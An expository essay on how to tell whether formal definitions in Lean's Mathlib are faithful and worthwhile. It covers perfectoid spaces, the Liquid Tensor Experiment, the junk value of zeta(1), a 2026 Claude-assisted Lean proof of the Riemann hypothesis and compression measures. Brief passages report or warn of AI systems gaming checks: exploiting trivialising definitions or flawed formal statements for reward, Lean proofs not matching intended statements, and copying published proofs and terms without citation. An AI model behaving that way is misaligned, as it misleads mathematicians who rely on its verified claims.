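The third version, in 2020, used Scott Morrison's general theory of sheaves and a different construction of the functions on Spec R, for which the gluing condition is obvious. This version went into Mathlib, whose maintainers review submissions much as journal editors do. Mathlib had 41,257 definitions in September 2022 (Brasca, 2022, *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*). Later slides by Rothgang, *Growing mathlib*, list 53 reviewers and about 116,000 definitions, many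 of them automatically generated. People who later try to prove things with the definitions therefore do much of the testing.

### Perfectoid spaces: a long definition with one example

In 2018 Buzzard, Johan Commelin and the topologist Patrick Massot decided to define perfectoid spaces in Lean. It took about eight months and 16,000 lines of code. Buzzard (2021) says in *What is the point of computers?* that one could summarise the result in one line, "let X be a perfectoid space", and that the project was partly a publicity stunt to make mathematicians notice proof assistants.

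The final definition is only a few lines long, and a specialist can compare it with Scholze's. But those lines depend on more than 3,000 definitions and statements with more than 30,000 links between them, according to the Lean community's *What is it about?*.

Buzzard, Commelin and Massot (2019) acknowledge in *Formalising perfectoid spaces* that they had tested their final definition very little. Their only example was the empty space, and even that took some work. This example shows that something satisfies the definition, which is not true of tidy fields, but it does not rule out a mistake that would make the empty space the only perfectoid space. When they revised the paper in May 2020, they were close to examples with one point and expected others to be harder. They also thought that formalising Scholze's theorems would take many person-decades with the technology of the time, an estimate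 made well before AI agents translated the Stacks Project.

The Lean definition also differs from the literature in two places. The space attached to a suitable ring has two natural topologies, and Roland Huber proved that they coincide, so mathematicians can use whichever is convenient. The team had not formalised his theorem, which would probably have taken months, so they had to pick one topology. For the same reason, they had to describe the functions on an open set in an unusual way. Both choices are equivalent to the standard ones, but Lean had not checked this, so a reader has to rely on the published literature for it.

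The lower layers of the definition were much better tested. The team proved universal properties for the completions of topological groups and rings, then used those completions to build the next layer, so a mistake in them would probably have blocked a later proof. Nothing used the top layer yet, so it had no such check. A long chain of definitions is therefore little evidence that the last one is right.

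### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The next large project did aim at a hard theorem. At the end of 2020, Scholze worried that only he and Clausen had carefully read the proof of their main theorem on liquid vector spaces, and he challenged people to check it by computer. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists took part. They finished on 14 July 2022 (Lean community, *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, 2022).

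The theorem states that the groups Extⁱ(M, V) are zero for every i ≥ 1, where M is a condensed group of measures and V is a kind of complete real vector space. Roughly, Ext¹(A, B) classifies the ways to build a group that contains B and whose quotient by B is A. If the team had defined Ext to be always 0, the theorem would have been trivial, and Lean would still have accepted it.

Team members joked about this after they finished, according to the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment*, and then asked themselves how anyone could tell. The statement depends on several thousand definitions, too many for most readers to go through. Commelin first thought of collecting the relevant ones in one place, but that quickly became messy. Commelin (2022), in *examples*, reports that Adam Topaz then suggested a folder of short files that prove the definitions behave as expected.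 The files include these checks:

- Real numbers: they form an ordered field in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least one, and any other such field is isomorphic to them in exactly one way.
- Measures: the group M matches a separate description of measures as continuous linear maps from functions to real numbers.
- Vector spaces: V has a norm with ‖rv‖ = |r|^p‖v‖ for a fixed p between 0 and 1, and the space of sequences for which the sum of |aᵢ|^p is finite is an example.
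- Ext: Ext¹(Z/n, Z/n) is isomorphic to Z/n for every non-zero n, and Ext has the universal property that mathematicians expect of it.

The calculation of Ext¹ is easy to check by hand for n = 2. One can build a group from two copies of Z/2 in two ways, as Z/2 × Z/2 or as Z/4, and these correspond to the two elements of Z/2. If Ext were always 0, there would be only one way.

Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, compare this to the duck test, which says that if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one. They accept that no such test can prove that a formal definition matches the idea in somebody's head. Some checks are stronger than others. Any ordered field that passes the check for the real numbers is the real numbers, up to relabelling, but a definition of Ext could be right for Z/n and still be wrong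 for condensed groups.

The universal property does the same for Ext, but only if the reader trusts the definition of a "δ-functor", which the team had to write themselves. Such a check replaces one definition the reader has to trust with another, which helps when the new one is simpler. In the files, the team also departs slightly from Clausen and Scholze by handling the size of the collection of test spaces in a way closer to Barwick and Haine's pyknotic sets.

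Commelin and Topaz add that mistakes that make a theorem trivial are rare in practice, because honest mathematicians have the real objects in mind while they write the proof. This is much less reassuring when the author is a program rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof.

### The value of the zeta function at 1

A function in Lean needs a value for every input of the right type, so whoever defines it must choose a value even where mathematicians would leave it undefined. For example, 1/0 is usually defined as 0. These "junk" values are harmless unless a theorem involves one. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how a junk value almost made the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis wrong.

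The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1. It extends to every other complex number except 1, where it has a pole, meaning that it grows without bound nearby. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at the negative even integers. David Loeffler's first Lean version made this claim about every complex number s, including 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the junk value Lean assigns to ζ(1) happened to be 0, the statement would be false merely because the real part of 1 is not 1/2.

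Nobody had chosen ζ(1), so nobody knew what it was. The Lean code starts from a function Λ₀ that has no poles and sets

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s) and ζ(s) = π^(s/2)Λ(s)/Γ(s/2).

At s = 1, the last term of Λ becomes 1/0, which Lean takes to be 0, and π^(1/2)/Γ(1/2) is 1. So ζ(1) = Λ₀(1) − 1. A delicate calculation showed that this equals (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. Loeffler and Stoll then proved in Lean that the value isn't 0, so the original statement was right by luck. Adding the condition s ≠ 1 would have avoided the problem.

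They made other choices deliberately. Mathlib already had a definition of the series f(1)/1^s + f(2)/2^s + …, but it required f(0) = 0 and excluded some of the functions number theorists use most. They tried functions defined only on the positive integers, found the repeated conversions a nuisance, and settled on functions defined on all the natural numbers, ignoring f(0). If the series does not converge absolutely, its value is 0. With f(n) = 1 and s = 1, the series therefore has the value 0 in Mathlib, while the zeta function has the value −0.98. The two agree wherever the real part of s is greater than 1. Neither definition is wrong, but a reader who doesn't know the conventions could easily misread a theorem about them.

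In 2020 Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich wrote another Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis, based on the alternating series 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − …. Loeffler and Stoll did not try to prove that the two versions are equivalent. Such a proof would be good evidence for both, since they were built differently. Loeffler and Stoll also warn that an AI system might appear to settle a famous conjecture when it has only exploited an oversight in the formal statement.

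### Four checks, and what they need

These projects suggest four ways to check whether a definition is faithful. To see how they differ, suppose someone defines a prime as a natural number whose only divisors are 1 and itself, forgetting to exclude 1.

- Known examples satisfy the definition. The numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 pass, so this check misses the mistake.
- Known non-examples fail it. The numbers 4, 6 and 9 fail, as they should, and the mistake comes to light only if somebody thinks of trying 1.
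- Standard lemmas follow from it. Unique factorisation does not, because 6 = 2·3 = 1·2·3, so anyone who tries to prove it will find the mistake without having thought of 1 beforehand.
- It is equivalent to an older definition. A proof of equivalence would get stuck at 1, and a complete proof would exclude every mistake that the older definition doesn't share.

All four checks rely on an earlier notion. We can call 7 a known example only because people already agreed that it is prime, and a lemma is standard only if people have already proved it about the notion. A wholly new concept has no older definition to compare with and no standard lemmas. If a new concept extends an old one, the old one can still supply tests where they overlap. For example, the maximal ideals of a polynomial ring over the complex numbers should correspond to the classical points.

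The proposer can also describe the concept in ordinary words and list examples and non-examples before anyone sees the formal definition. A judge can then check that the code agrees with the description. This catches mistakes in the code, but it doesn't show whether the concept was worth describing, because the proposer chose the list.

Some checks don't need an earlier notion. A judge can ask for an object that satisfies the definition, preferably not an empty or trivial one, and for a similar object that doesn't. The judge can also check that isomorphic objects get the same answer and that no theorem depends on a junk value. Tidy fields fail immediately, and the 2020 perfectoid definition would have counted as barely tested, but a gerrymandered definition can pass all of these checks.

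## The 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis: verified but not yet understood

Loeffler and Stoll's care over the value of ζ(1) soon mattered. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Others confirmed within a day that it proves the right statement, but two weeks later mathematicians were still working out how the proof works.

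### What the hypothesis says about primes

The von Mangoldt sum up to X adds log p for each positive power of a prime p among the numbers from 1 to X. For X = 10, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 contribute log 2 each, 3 and 9 contribute log 3 each, and 5 and 7 contribute log 5 and log 7. The total is log 2520, or about 7.83. For X = 100, the sum is about 94.05. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the sum divided by X tends to 1 as X grows, but they also want to know how much the sum can differ from X.

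The zeros of the zeta function determine this. A zero with real part β adds to the sum a wave whose height grows like X^β. The Riemann hypothesis is that β is 1/2 for every zero except the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which have almost no effect. This implies that the error is not much larger than √X. For X = 10⁸, √X is 10⁴, whereas a zero with real part 7/8 could cause errors on the scale of 10⁷.

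### The release and the four criteria

Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note but no conventional paper, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function used to study primes that leave a given remainder on division by a fixed number. In the note, Alpöge dates the main work from 6 October to 16 November. He mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but three days later said the figure was a joke, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He warned in a footnote that his account of Claude's parts of the argument, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

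A joint statement the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof against four criteria from a post on the Xena blog:

- The statement is correct. Alpöge proved Mathlib's own version, which experts had already examined. Its wording excludes s = 1, so Lean's junk value for ζ(1) cannot affect it.
- The library compiles. Dozens of people built it without errors and got the same exported proof.
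- The code proves that statement. Members of the community put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. Without this check, someone could have changed the notation inside the library so that a different theorem looked like the Riemann hypothesis.
- The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. For two of the checkers there is also a formal proof, which takes set theory for granted, that they never accept an invalid argument. The checkers ran on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

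Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the hypothesis as an assumption. HeadTopics reports that he also checked whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This tests Mathlib's definitions as well as Alpöge's proof, since a faulty definition of the zeta function would probably block those derivations. Loeffler and Stoll's project had already tested the definitions of L-functions by using them to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions.

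The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem. The prize's conditions include an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In early December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 1 December people had raised minor technical and terminological points about the proof, but Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported no documented serious error.

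### Why a bad definition cannot spoil the theorem

Alpöge's library has its own definitions, which very few people have read. It is still reasonable to trust a theorem whose proof depends on them, and a much smaller proof shows why.

Suppose a program tries to prove that for every number N there is a prime greater than N, using Mathlib's definition of "prime". It defines an *atom* as a positive whole number whose only divisors are 1 and itself, which is a faulty definition of a prime because it includes 1. It multiplies the numbers from 1 to N, adds 1, and picks an atom that divides the result. It then claims that this atom is greater than N, because dividing the result by any number from 2 to N leaves remainder 1. Lean rejects the claim because the atom might be 1. The program can correct the definition, or keep it and write "atom other than 1" from then on. Either way, it ends up with a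 correct proof of the theorem about primes.

The argument for the Riemann hypothesis has the same steps:

1. The final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, and the separate file makes this easy to confirm.
2. Every definition that Alpöge and Claude added is eliminable, so a far longer proof in Mathlib's vocabulary alone exists in principle.
3. A new term that doesn't mean what its name suggests can therefore mislead a reader, but it cannot make the final theorem false.

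This holds even for a definition that nothing satisfies, such as "tidy field". To apply a theorem about tidy fields to some field, a proof must first show that the field is tidy. It can do that only under a contradictory assumption, and deriving a contradiction from such an assumption is legitimate.

A mistake in the statement is far more serious. "Every positive whole number is divisible by an atom" is true because 1 is an atom. A reader who took "atom" to mean "prime" would believe something false, since no prime divides 1. According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, people recently found that some of OpenAI's Lean proofs did not match the intended statement or relied on non-standard assumptions.

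A formal proof's assumptions need to be checked as carefully as its statement. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to the Dedekind zeta functions of two families of number fields. Its Lean code takes three theorems from the literature as axioms, and Root.cz notes that somebody still has to check that the axioms match the published theorems. If an axiom relied on a faulty definition, it could be false, and so could the conclusion.

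Anyone can use the Riemann hypothesis without opening Alpöge's archive, and many results that mathematicians had proved assuming it are now theorems. But anyone who wants to adapt the argument to another problem, or find a simpler proof, has to understand the objects in the middle of the proof. In the small example, a student who learned from the program's code would learn the concept of atoms and the habit of writing "other than 1". *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) distinguishes formalisation that clarifies every step of an argument from code that only verifies the final statement. Alpöge's archive was the second kind when he released it.

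### The theta tower

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of Weil's Riemann hypothesis for certain curves over finite fields. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions of an equation. Suppose there are N solutions, and some non-zero polynomial of degree d in one variable vanishes to order m at each of them. A polynomial has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity, so mN ≤ d and N ≤ d/m. The bound is good if m is large compared with d.

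We can test for multiplicity by differentiating. For example, (x − 1)² and its derivative 2(x − 1) are both 0 at x = 1. Whole numbers have multiplicities too, since 2² divides 12, but there is no equally good way to differentiate a whole number. This was the obstacle to copying Stepanov's proof.

In passages that the blog thezvi quotes from the note, Alpöge says that he and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. The simplest theta function is

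θ = 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …,

where the exponents are the squares. In θ² = 1 + 4q + 4q² + 4q⁴ + 8q⁵ + …, the coefficient of qⁿ is the number of ways to write n as a sum of two squares, counting signs and order. For 5 there are eight, since we can take ±1 and ±2 in either order. Theta functions are examples of automorphic forms, which are functions with a large group of symmetries. A theta lift uses a theta function Θ(g, h) of two variables, each ranging over its own group, to turn an automorphic form f on one group into an automorphic form F on the other:

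F(h) = ∫ f(g) Θ(g, h) dg.

Number theorists have used such lifts since the 1970s, but this chain is unusually long. Each lift imitates multiplicity, and Claude suggested using √X of them to study the von Mangoldt sum up to X. For X = 10⁸, that means 10,000 lifts.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a guide that explains the core argument in 15 steps. As Root.cz summarises it, the proof constructs objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 2^m but smaller than 2^m in absolute value has to be 0. Similarly, a polynomial with more zeros than its degree allows has to be the zero polynomial. Rubinstein also finds that the argument involves elliptic curves with complex multiplication, which have extra symmetries. One example is y² = x³ − x, the curve with eight points modulo 5, because replacing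 x by −x and y by iy leaves the equation true.

A Zagreb group led by Siniša Slijepčević went further into the construction, which he calls the theta tower. He told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that at least ten accounts of the proof appeared within a day of its release, but they covered only the top 15 to 20 per cent, and the precise construction of the tower lay much deeper. Several dozen AI agents worked on it for four days, and mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to keep them on track. Slijepčević thinks the most valuable ideas are probably in this part.

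His group also recognised results of two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, in some of the key steps. Nobody had credited them in the code, so someone reading only the archive could have mistaken their work for Claude's invention. To decide what is new in a machine's proof, a judge needs to know the literature as well as the code.

Even the name "theta tower" is older than the proof. Anthropic's August 2026 record of Claude's earlier attempts on the hypothesis lists a "theta tower/Rallis" route among the dead ends, and Stephen Rallis had studied towers of theta lifts decades before. But in the August attempt Claude was looking for a positivity argument, while the November proof sets divisibility against size, so the two constructions may have little in common besides the name.

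The evidence so far suggests that the tower combines mostly known ingredients in a new way. That would not count against it, since perfectoid spaces also had familiar ingredients. But as of early December, the tower was a step in one proof and had no theory of its own. Axiom Math's extension to Dedekind zeta functions is the closest thing to a use beyond that proof. If the extension is correct, the method works for more than the functions it was built for, although Dedekind zeta functions are closely related to the Riemann zeta function.

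A better test would be to carry out the construction over a function field, where ordinary multiplicity already exists. If the chain of lifts reproduced it there, the tower would have a good claim to be the right version of multiplicity for whole numbers. It would also belong to the "bridge" between numbers and functions that Weil described to his sister. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, expects something similar from a proof that people understand, "something like a Rosetta Stone" for different branches of mathematics.

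### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions of the proof. One has about 76,000 lines, 99.6 per cent fewer than the original. The other has about 300,000 and is meant to be easier to read. Both prove the same results as the original. Rubinstein finished checking the shorter one the next day and found no errors. Alpöge had already acknowledged that much of his code was unnecessary, according to *Riemann hypothesis*.

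Shortening a proof can show which definitions it needs, but the definitions that survive may not be important outside the proof. A 50-symbol phrase that occurs three times takes 150 symbols to write out. Giving it a one-symbol name reduces this to about 54, with 50 for the phrase, one to introduce the name and three to use it. Naming any long phrase that occurs at least twice therefore saves space, whether or not the phrase is useful elsewhere. The version meant for readers is also about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest code is not the easiest to read.

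Claude helped write the original and both short versions, so the definitions they share may reflect its habits. It would be more persuasive if a different system defined the same objects, starting from the final statement and a sketch of the argument.

Written explanations have also grown quickly. The rh-lean-roadmap project has produced 1,687 pages, and Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared a 1,155-page version. Root.cz reports that AI did much of the work on both, and that no independent person had reviewed either in full by 1 December. The second version of Rubinstein's own exposition has 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

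Slijepčević says a professional mathematician could now read and check the whole proof, but would probably need several years. He believes a shorter and more elegant proof exists. Mathematicians have several incomplete approaches to the Riemann hypothesis, some very elegant, each with a gap that nobody has been able to fill. He suggests an idea buried in the new proof might fill one. If that worked, the idea would have proved useful in an argument it was not designed for, which is much better evidence of its value than surviving a round of compression.

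### OpenAI's October manuscripts

OpenAI had published a much larger body of machine mathematics on 6 October, the day Alpöge's timeline begins. It contained 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked for new ideas in 38 of these groups, chosen because their problems are prominent. An AI system read the manuscripts in each group, usually picked out up to three devices, and compared them with earlier work. The survey found many devices that looked new, but no foundational theory on the scale of perfectoid spaces or of motives (the common source that Grothendieck hoped to find for different cohomology theories). Nobody had refereed the manuscripts, and Xie calls the novelty judgments provisional.

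One manuscript claims that neither the zeta function nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part greater than 7/8. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis superseded this claim within weeks. The manuscript's argument uses sextic residue symbols, which do for sixth powers what Legendre's symbol does for squares. Xie judges that the parts are mostly familiar and the overall plan leans towards new. Throughout the survey, Xie repeatedly finds established methods in new settings, and also some rediscoveries without citation.

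Another manuscript contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a rational solution, which would settle Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers. No algorithm can do this for integer solutions, and the obvious way to extend that result is to define the integers within the rationals using only polynomial equations. People had expected to need such a definition, but the claimed proof does without one. If the proof is right, the definition may still be worth having, but the problem that made people look for it didn't require it. OpenAI released no Lean version of this argument.

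Other people soon used some of the results, and *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several examples. Murphy used the formalised zero-free region in proofs about class numbers, which needed only the theorem's statement. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam extended a bound on the complexity of matrix multiplication from the complex numbers to all fields, and Harald Schilly used parts of OpenAI's arguments about distance sets in further proofs. Xie applied a lemma about logical circuits of depth three to circuits of every fixed depth. All of them reused theorems, lemmas or arguments, which is some evidence that the devices are fruitful but not that anybody has adopted a new definition.

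There are good reasons not to read too much into this. Most of the problems in the release were old and stated in existing mathematical terms, and a system that succeeds by proving them is unlikely to present a definition for its own sake. A survey that picks a few devices from each group could also easily miss a new notion spread over several manuscripts.

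## Turning naturalness, unification and payoff into tests

By early December 2026 the theta tower had helped prove a famous theorem, but nobody could yet say whether it was a good notion or just a successful one. The table compares the seven cases so far, with perfectoid spaces and condensed sets in separate rows.

| Case | Rivals | First good evidence | Delay | What an outsider could have checked at the time |
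|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifolds | Five definitions by 1930, based on equations, charts or cells | Whitney's theorem that charts and subsets of R^N give the same objects | 82 years from Riemann's lecture | That Poincaré's first two constructions disagree about the Möbius band |
| Schemes | The foundations of Weil, Zariski and Serre; Chevalley and Nagata's schemes | The Picard scheme's answer to an old Italian problem | A few years; fourteen to Deligne's proof | That prime ideals match maps to fields and make Spec functorial |
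| Perfectoid spaces | Kedlaya and Liu's parallel work | New cases of the weight-monodromy conjecture | None, since both came in one paper | The new theorem, whose statement needs no perfectoid spaces |
| Condensed sets | Pyknotic sets, later light condensed sets | A short proof of coherent duality | Weeks; a revision came over four years later | The problem of size |
| Inter-universal Teichmüller theory | Scholze and Stix's simplified version, Joshi's repaired one | None that outsiders accept | Fourteen years so far | That the papers gave no weaker bound and recovered no trusted theorem |
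| Concepts from programs (refactorable numbers) | Everything else HR built and ranked | Two mathematicians had already defined the same numbers | Colton learned of this later | That every odd one is a square |
| Schemes in Lean | Three versions, equivalent on paper | Strickland's definition of localisation saved hundreds of lines | About two years | Whether Lean can prove that Spec R is a scheme |
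| The theta tower | None known | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepts | None for the theorem; no settled use elsewhere yet | That the final statement is right |

The table is a poor guide to spotting good definitions, because most of its rows are successes. Mathematicians write histories of successful definitions, such as schemes, but rarely of forgotten ones. Suppose mathematicians propose 1,000 definitions, 10 of which turn out to be good, and some promising sign appears in 9 of those 10 and in a tenth of the other 990. A historian who studies only the good ones will find the sign in nearly all of them. But 99 of the bad ones have it too, so a new definition with the sign has only about an 8 per cent chance of being good (9 in 108).

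We need to know how often bad definitions have a sign to judge how much evidence it provides, and for most signs nobody has counted. Aggarwal and colleagues say that mathematical interest can be "impossible to define", especially for new ideas. A judge can manage without a definition of interest if there are tests that worthless definitions usually fail. We should first check any proposed test by trying to pass it with a worthless definition.

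### Naturalness

A universal property describes an object by its maps to or from all other objects, which fixes it up to unique isomorphism. Spec R has such a property, which a careful reader could have checked in 1960. For any scheme X, maps from X to Spec R correspond exactly to ring maps from R to the ring of functions on X. Any other scheme with this property is isomorphic to Spec R, so the construction involves no arbitrary choices.

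Worthless objects have universal properties too. For example, let A be the ring Z[x, y]/(f), where f = x¹⁷ + 5xy³ − 12, a polynomial nobody has reason to care about. The ring maps from A to any ring R correspond exactly to the pairs of elements of R that solve f = 0. The same is true of any other polynomial. Even the ring with one element has a universal property, since every ring has exactly one map to it.

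The property means much more when people wanted to describe the maps before they had the object. Italian geometers had studied moving families of curves for decades before Grothendieck defined the Picard scheme as the space whose maps describe such families. So in the best version of this test, the judge picks a question about maps that was posed in the older literature and checks whether the proposer's object answers it.

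Spec is also functorial, meaning it respects maps and their composition. But the rule that sends every ring to a single point, and every ring map to the identity map on that point, is functorial too, and it loses all information about the ring.

Some good definitions, however, aren't functorial. The centre of a group consists of the elements that commute with all the others, and group theorists use it constantly. Let S₃ be the group of the six rearrangements of three objects. We can map the two-element group into S₃ by sending its non-trivial element to a swap, then map S₃ back by recording whether a rearrangement is even or odd. Applying both maps in turn returns each element of the two-element group to itself. If taking centres were functorial, there would be corresponding maps between the centres that did the same. But the two-element group is its own centre, while the centre of S₃ has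 only one element, so those maps would send both elements to the same element and couldn't return each to itself.

Uniqueness theorems, such as the one for the Legendre symbol, are better evidence. But a proposer can contrive one by adding conditions until only one object is left, just as 7 is the only odd number between 6 and 8. The judge should therefore check whether mathematicians had an independent reason to want each condition. Number theorists already wanted functions that respect multiplication, so that condition wasn't invented to single out the Legendre symbol.

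We can also change a definition slightly and check whether it still picks out the same objects. Take the Lipschitz functions with constant less than 5, the example from one of Coumans and Consoli's interviews. If we measure the outputs in centimetres instead of metres, the 5 becomes 500. The class of functions that are Lipschitz for *some* constant stays the same under any change of units, which suggests that it is the more natural notion. But a definition that nothing satisfies is even more stable, so the judge should ask for an example before applying this test. There are no tidy fields, for instance, and there are still none if we replace "finitely many elements" in the definition with "fewer than a hundred elements".

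Schemes do well on this test. When Grothendieck and Dieudonné dropped separatedness, the analogue of the Hausdorff condition, from the definition of *schéma*, the theory needed little more than a change of vocabulary.

Rediscovery seems the hardest sign to fake, because if two people who have never met write down the same definition, neither one's habits can explain it. With AI systems, it is much harder to know whether two proposers are independent. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) tested four systems on ten research problems with no published solutions. Three systems solved the second problem, contributed by Richard Schwartz, and all did so by translating his published proof of a similar problem. Several of the solutions also copied terms such as "bends", and even labels, from his earlier paper without citing it. A reader who saw only these solutions might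 conclude that the problem calls for the notion of a bend, when the term came from a single paper.

Suppose two systems each propose a certain useless definition once in 1,000 attempts. If the systems are independent, both will propose it about once in a million paired attempts. But if the idea comes from a text that both trained on, both might propose it about once in 1,000, and the second proposal adds almost no evidence to the first.

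Gangloff similarly argues that agreement among mathematicians with the same education may reflect only what they have learned to value together, so one has to check whether it extends to other communities. In Mathlib, a single set of weights predicted which theorems three different groups single out, with 91 to 99 per cent of the predictive power of weights fitted to each group. But in Metamath, the same weights did worse than guessing at picking out results with ordinary names, such as "commutative law", so the agreement did not extend to that kind of result.

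A fair test of machine rediscovery would use systems whose training texts overlap as little as possible. The judges would give each system the problem but none of the proposer's vocabulary. Few historical rediscoveries were this independent. Cartier and Martineau both suggested using all the prime ideals of a ring, but they worked in the same Paris circle as Serre and Grothendieck. Krull's earlier proposal is better evidence, though he had lectured on it in Paris.

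### Unification

The best-known account of unification is the philosopher Philip Kitcher's, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. He thinks science explains things by reusing the same patterns of derivation. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them and a record of which steps follow from which. A set of derivations unifies our beliefs better if it reaches more conclusions, uses fewer patterns, and has patterns that are more *stringent*, meaning harder for an argument to fit.

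One of his examples from mathematics is the definition of a group. The usual axioms require an associative multiplication, an identity and inverses. A finite group can also be defined as a non-empty finite set with an associative multiplication in which we can cancel, so that ab = ac implies b = c and ba = ca implies b = c. The set must be finite, since the positive whole numbers under addition satisfy the other conditions but have no identity. The usual axioms allow one derivation of each major theorem to cover both finite and infinite groups, whereas the special axioms for finite groups would require different patterns of derivation for the two cases.

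Stringency matters because without it the best pattern would be "α, therefore α". With this single pattern we can derive everything we believe, each statement from itself. Kitcher can exclude it because any statement fits it. But he gives no general way to measure stringency, or to weigh it against the number of patterns and conclusions, so a computer couldn't calculate his score as it stands.

A definition can also make two patterns look like one. Tappenden's "is a milkshake or Saturn" lets us state theorems as if they were about a single kind of thing, but their proofs will usually treat milkshakes and Saturn separately. A judge can check for this by writing out the definition in full and seeing whether the proofs split into the cases it joined. A proposer could avoid the split by choosing a theorem such as "every milkshake-or-Saturn has mass", but nearly everything else has mass too. To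 justify the merged notion, the proposer needs a theorem that holds for all its cases, has one proof for all of them, and fails for most other things.

Schemes passed this test in 1960. The same argument finds the one or two points of Z[√−5] over a prime number and the points of a parabola over a point of a line, without separate cases for arithmetic and geometry.

A keen enough unifier may still find patterns that aren't there. Roland, in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, argues that Kitcher has no satisfactory answer, because Kitcher's way of choosing between rival patterns relies on a choice that the unifier should not yet have made. An artificial concept cannot make a false statement provable, which partly protects mathematics, but it can still waste many people's time.

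### Compression

Kitcher's idea has a modern form that a computer can calculate. If a definition reveals a common pattern, using it should shorten the literature. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that human mathematics is the small part of all valid deductions that compresses well.

They start with how we write numbers. If the only symbol is 1, the number 999 takes 999 symbols. With names for ten and a hundred, it takes 27, nine of each kind. This works because the order of the ones doesn't matter. Strings in which order matters are much harder to shorten. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 letters that use only *a* and *b*. If we name 100 strings of our choice, we can write only about 10,500 expressions with one or two symbols, so about 99 per cent of the 20-letter strings still need at least three.

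Mathlib behaves more like the numbers. Aksenov and colleagues measured each item's length as written and its length after expanding every definition down to basic symbols. The written length hardly changes with each added layer of definitions, while the expanded length roughly doubles. The longest item expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Most strings don't compress at all, so this is a fact about mathematics and a reason to take compression seriously as a sign.

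It is harder to tell how much of the compression comes from a particular definition. One of Aksenov and colleagues' measures divides an item's expanded length by its written length. A trivial special case of the item that expands to 10¹⁰⁴ symbols could be stated in one line, and it would have an enormous ratio while adding nothing. Aksenov and colleagues note that Mathlib contains such trivial specialisations, and they warn that the measure might lead a program towards abstraction for its own sake. They also tried naming only items that resemble definitions, leaving out the theorems, and found that this gave little compression.

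A better score counts only what a definition saves. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, discuss one that comes from work on program synthesis. For a collection of texts P and a new definition A, it is

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten with A).

Suppose a phrase of 25 symbols occurs 40 times in P. Writing it out each time takes 25·40 = 1,000 symbols. With a one-symbol name, we need 25 symbols for the phrase, 1 to introduce the name and 40 to use it, for a total of 66. So U(A) is 1,000 − 66 = 934.

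Now suppose the proposer wrote 38 of those 40 uses. The two uses by outsiders take 50 symbols without the name and 28 with it, so counting only those lowers the score to 22. In general, a phrase of L symbols that occurs n times scores (L − 1)(n − 1) − 2. An AI system that writes thousands of pages can make n as large as its operators want. The judge should therefore count only texts that the proposer had no part in, preferably ones older than the definition.

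This still doesn't exclude worthless definitions. Mathematicians everywhere write "without loss of generality", and they aren't trying to raise its score. Shortening this 26-character phrase to WLOG saves a lot of space, but it doesn't express a mathematical distinction.

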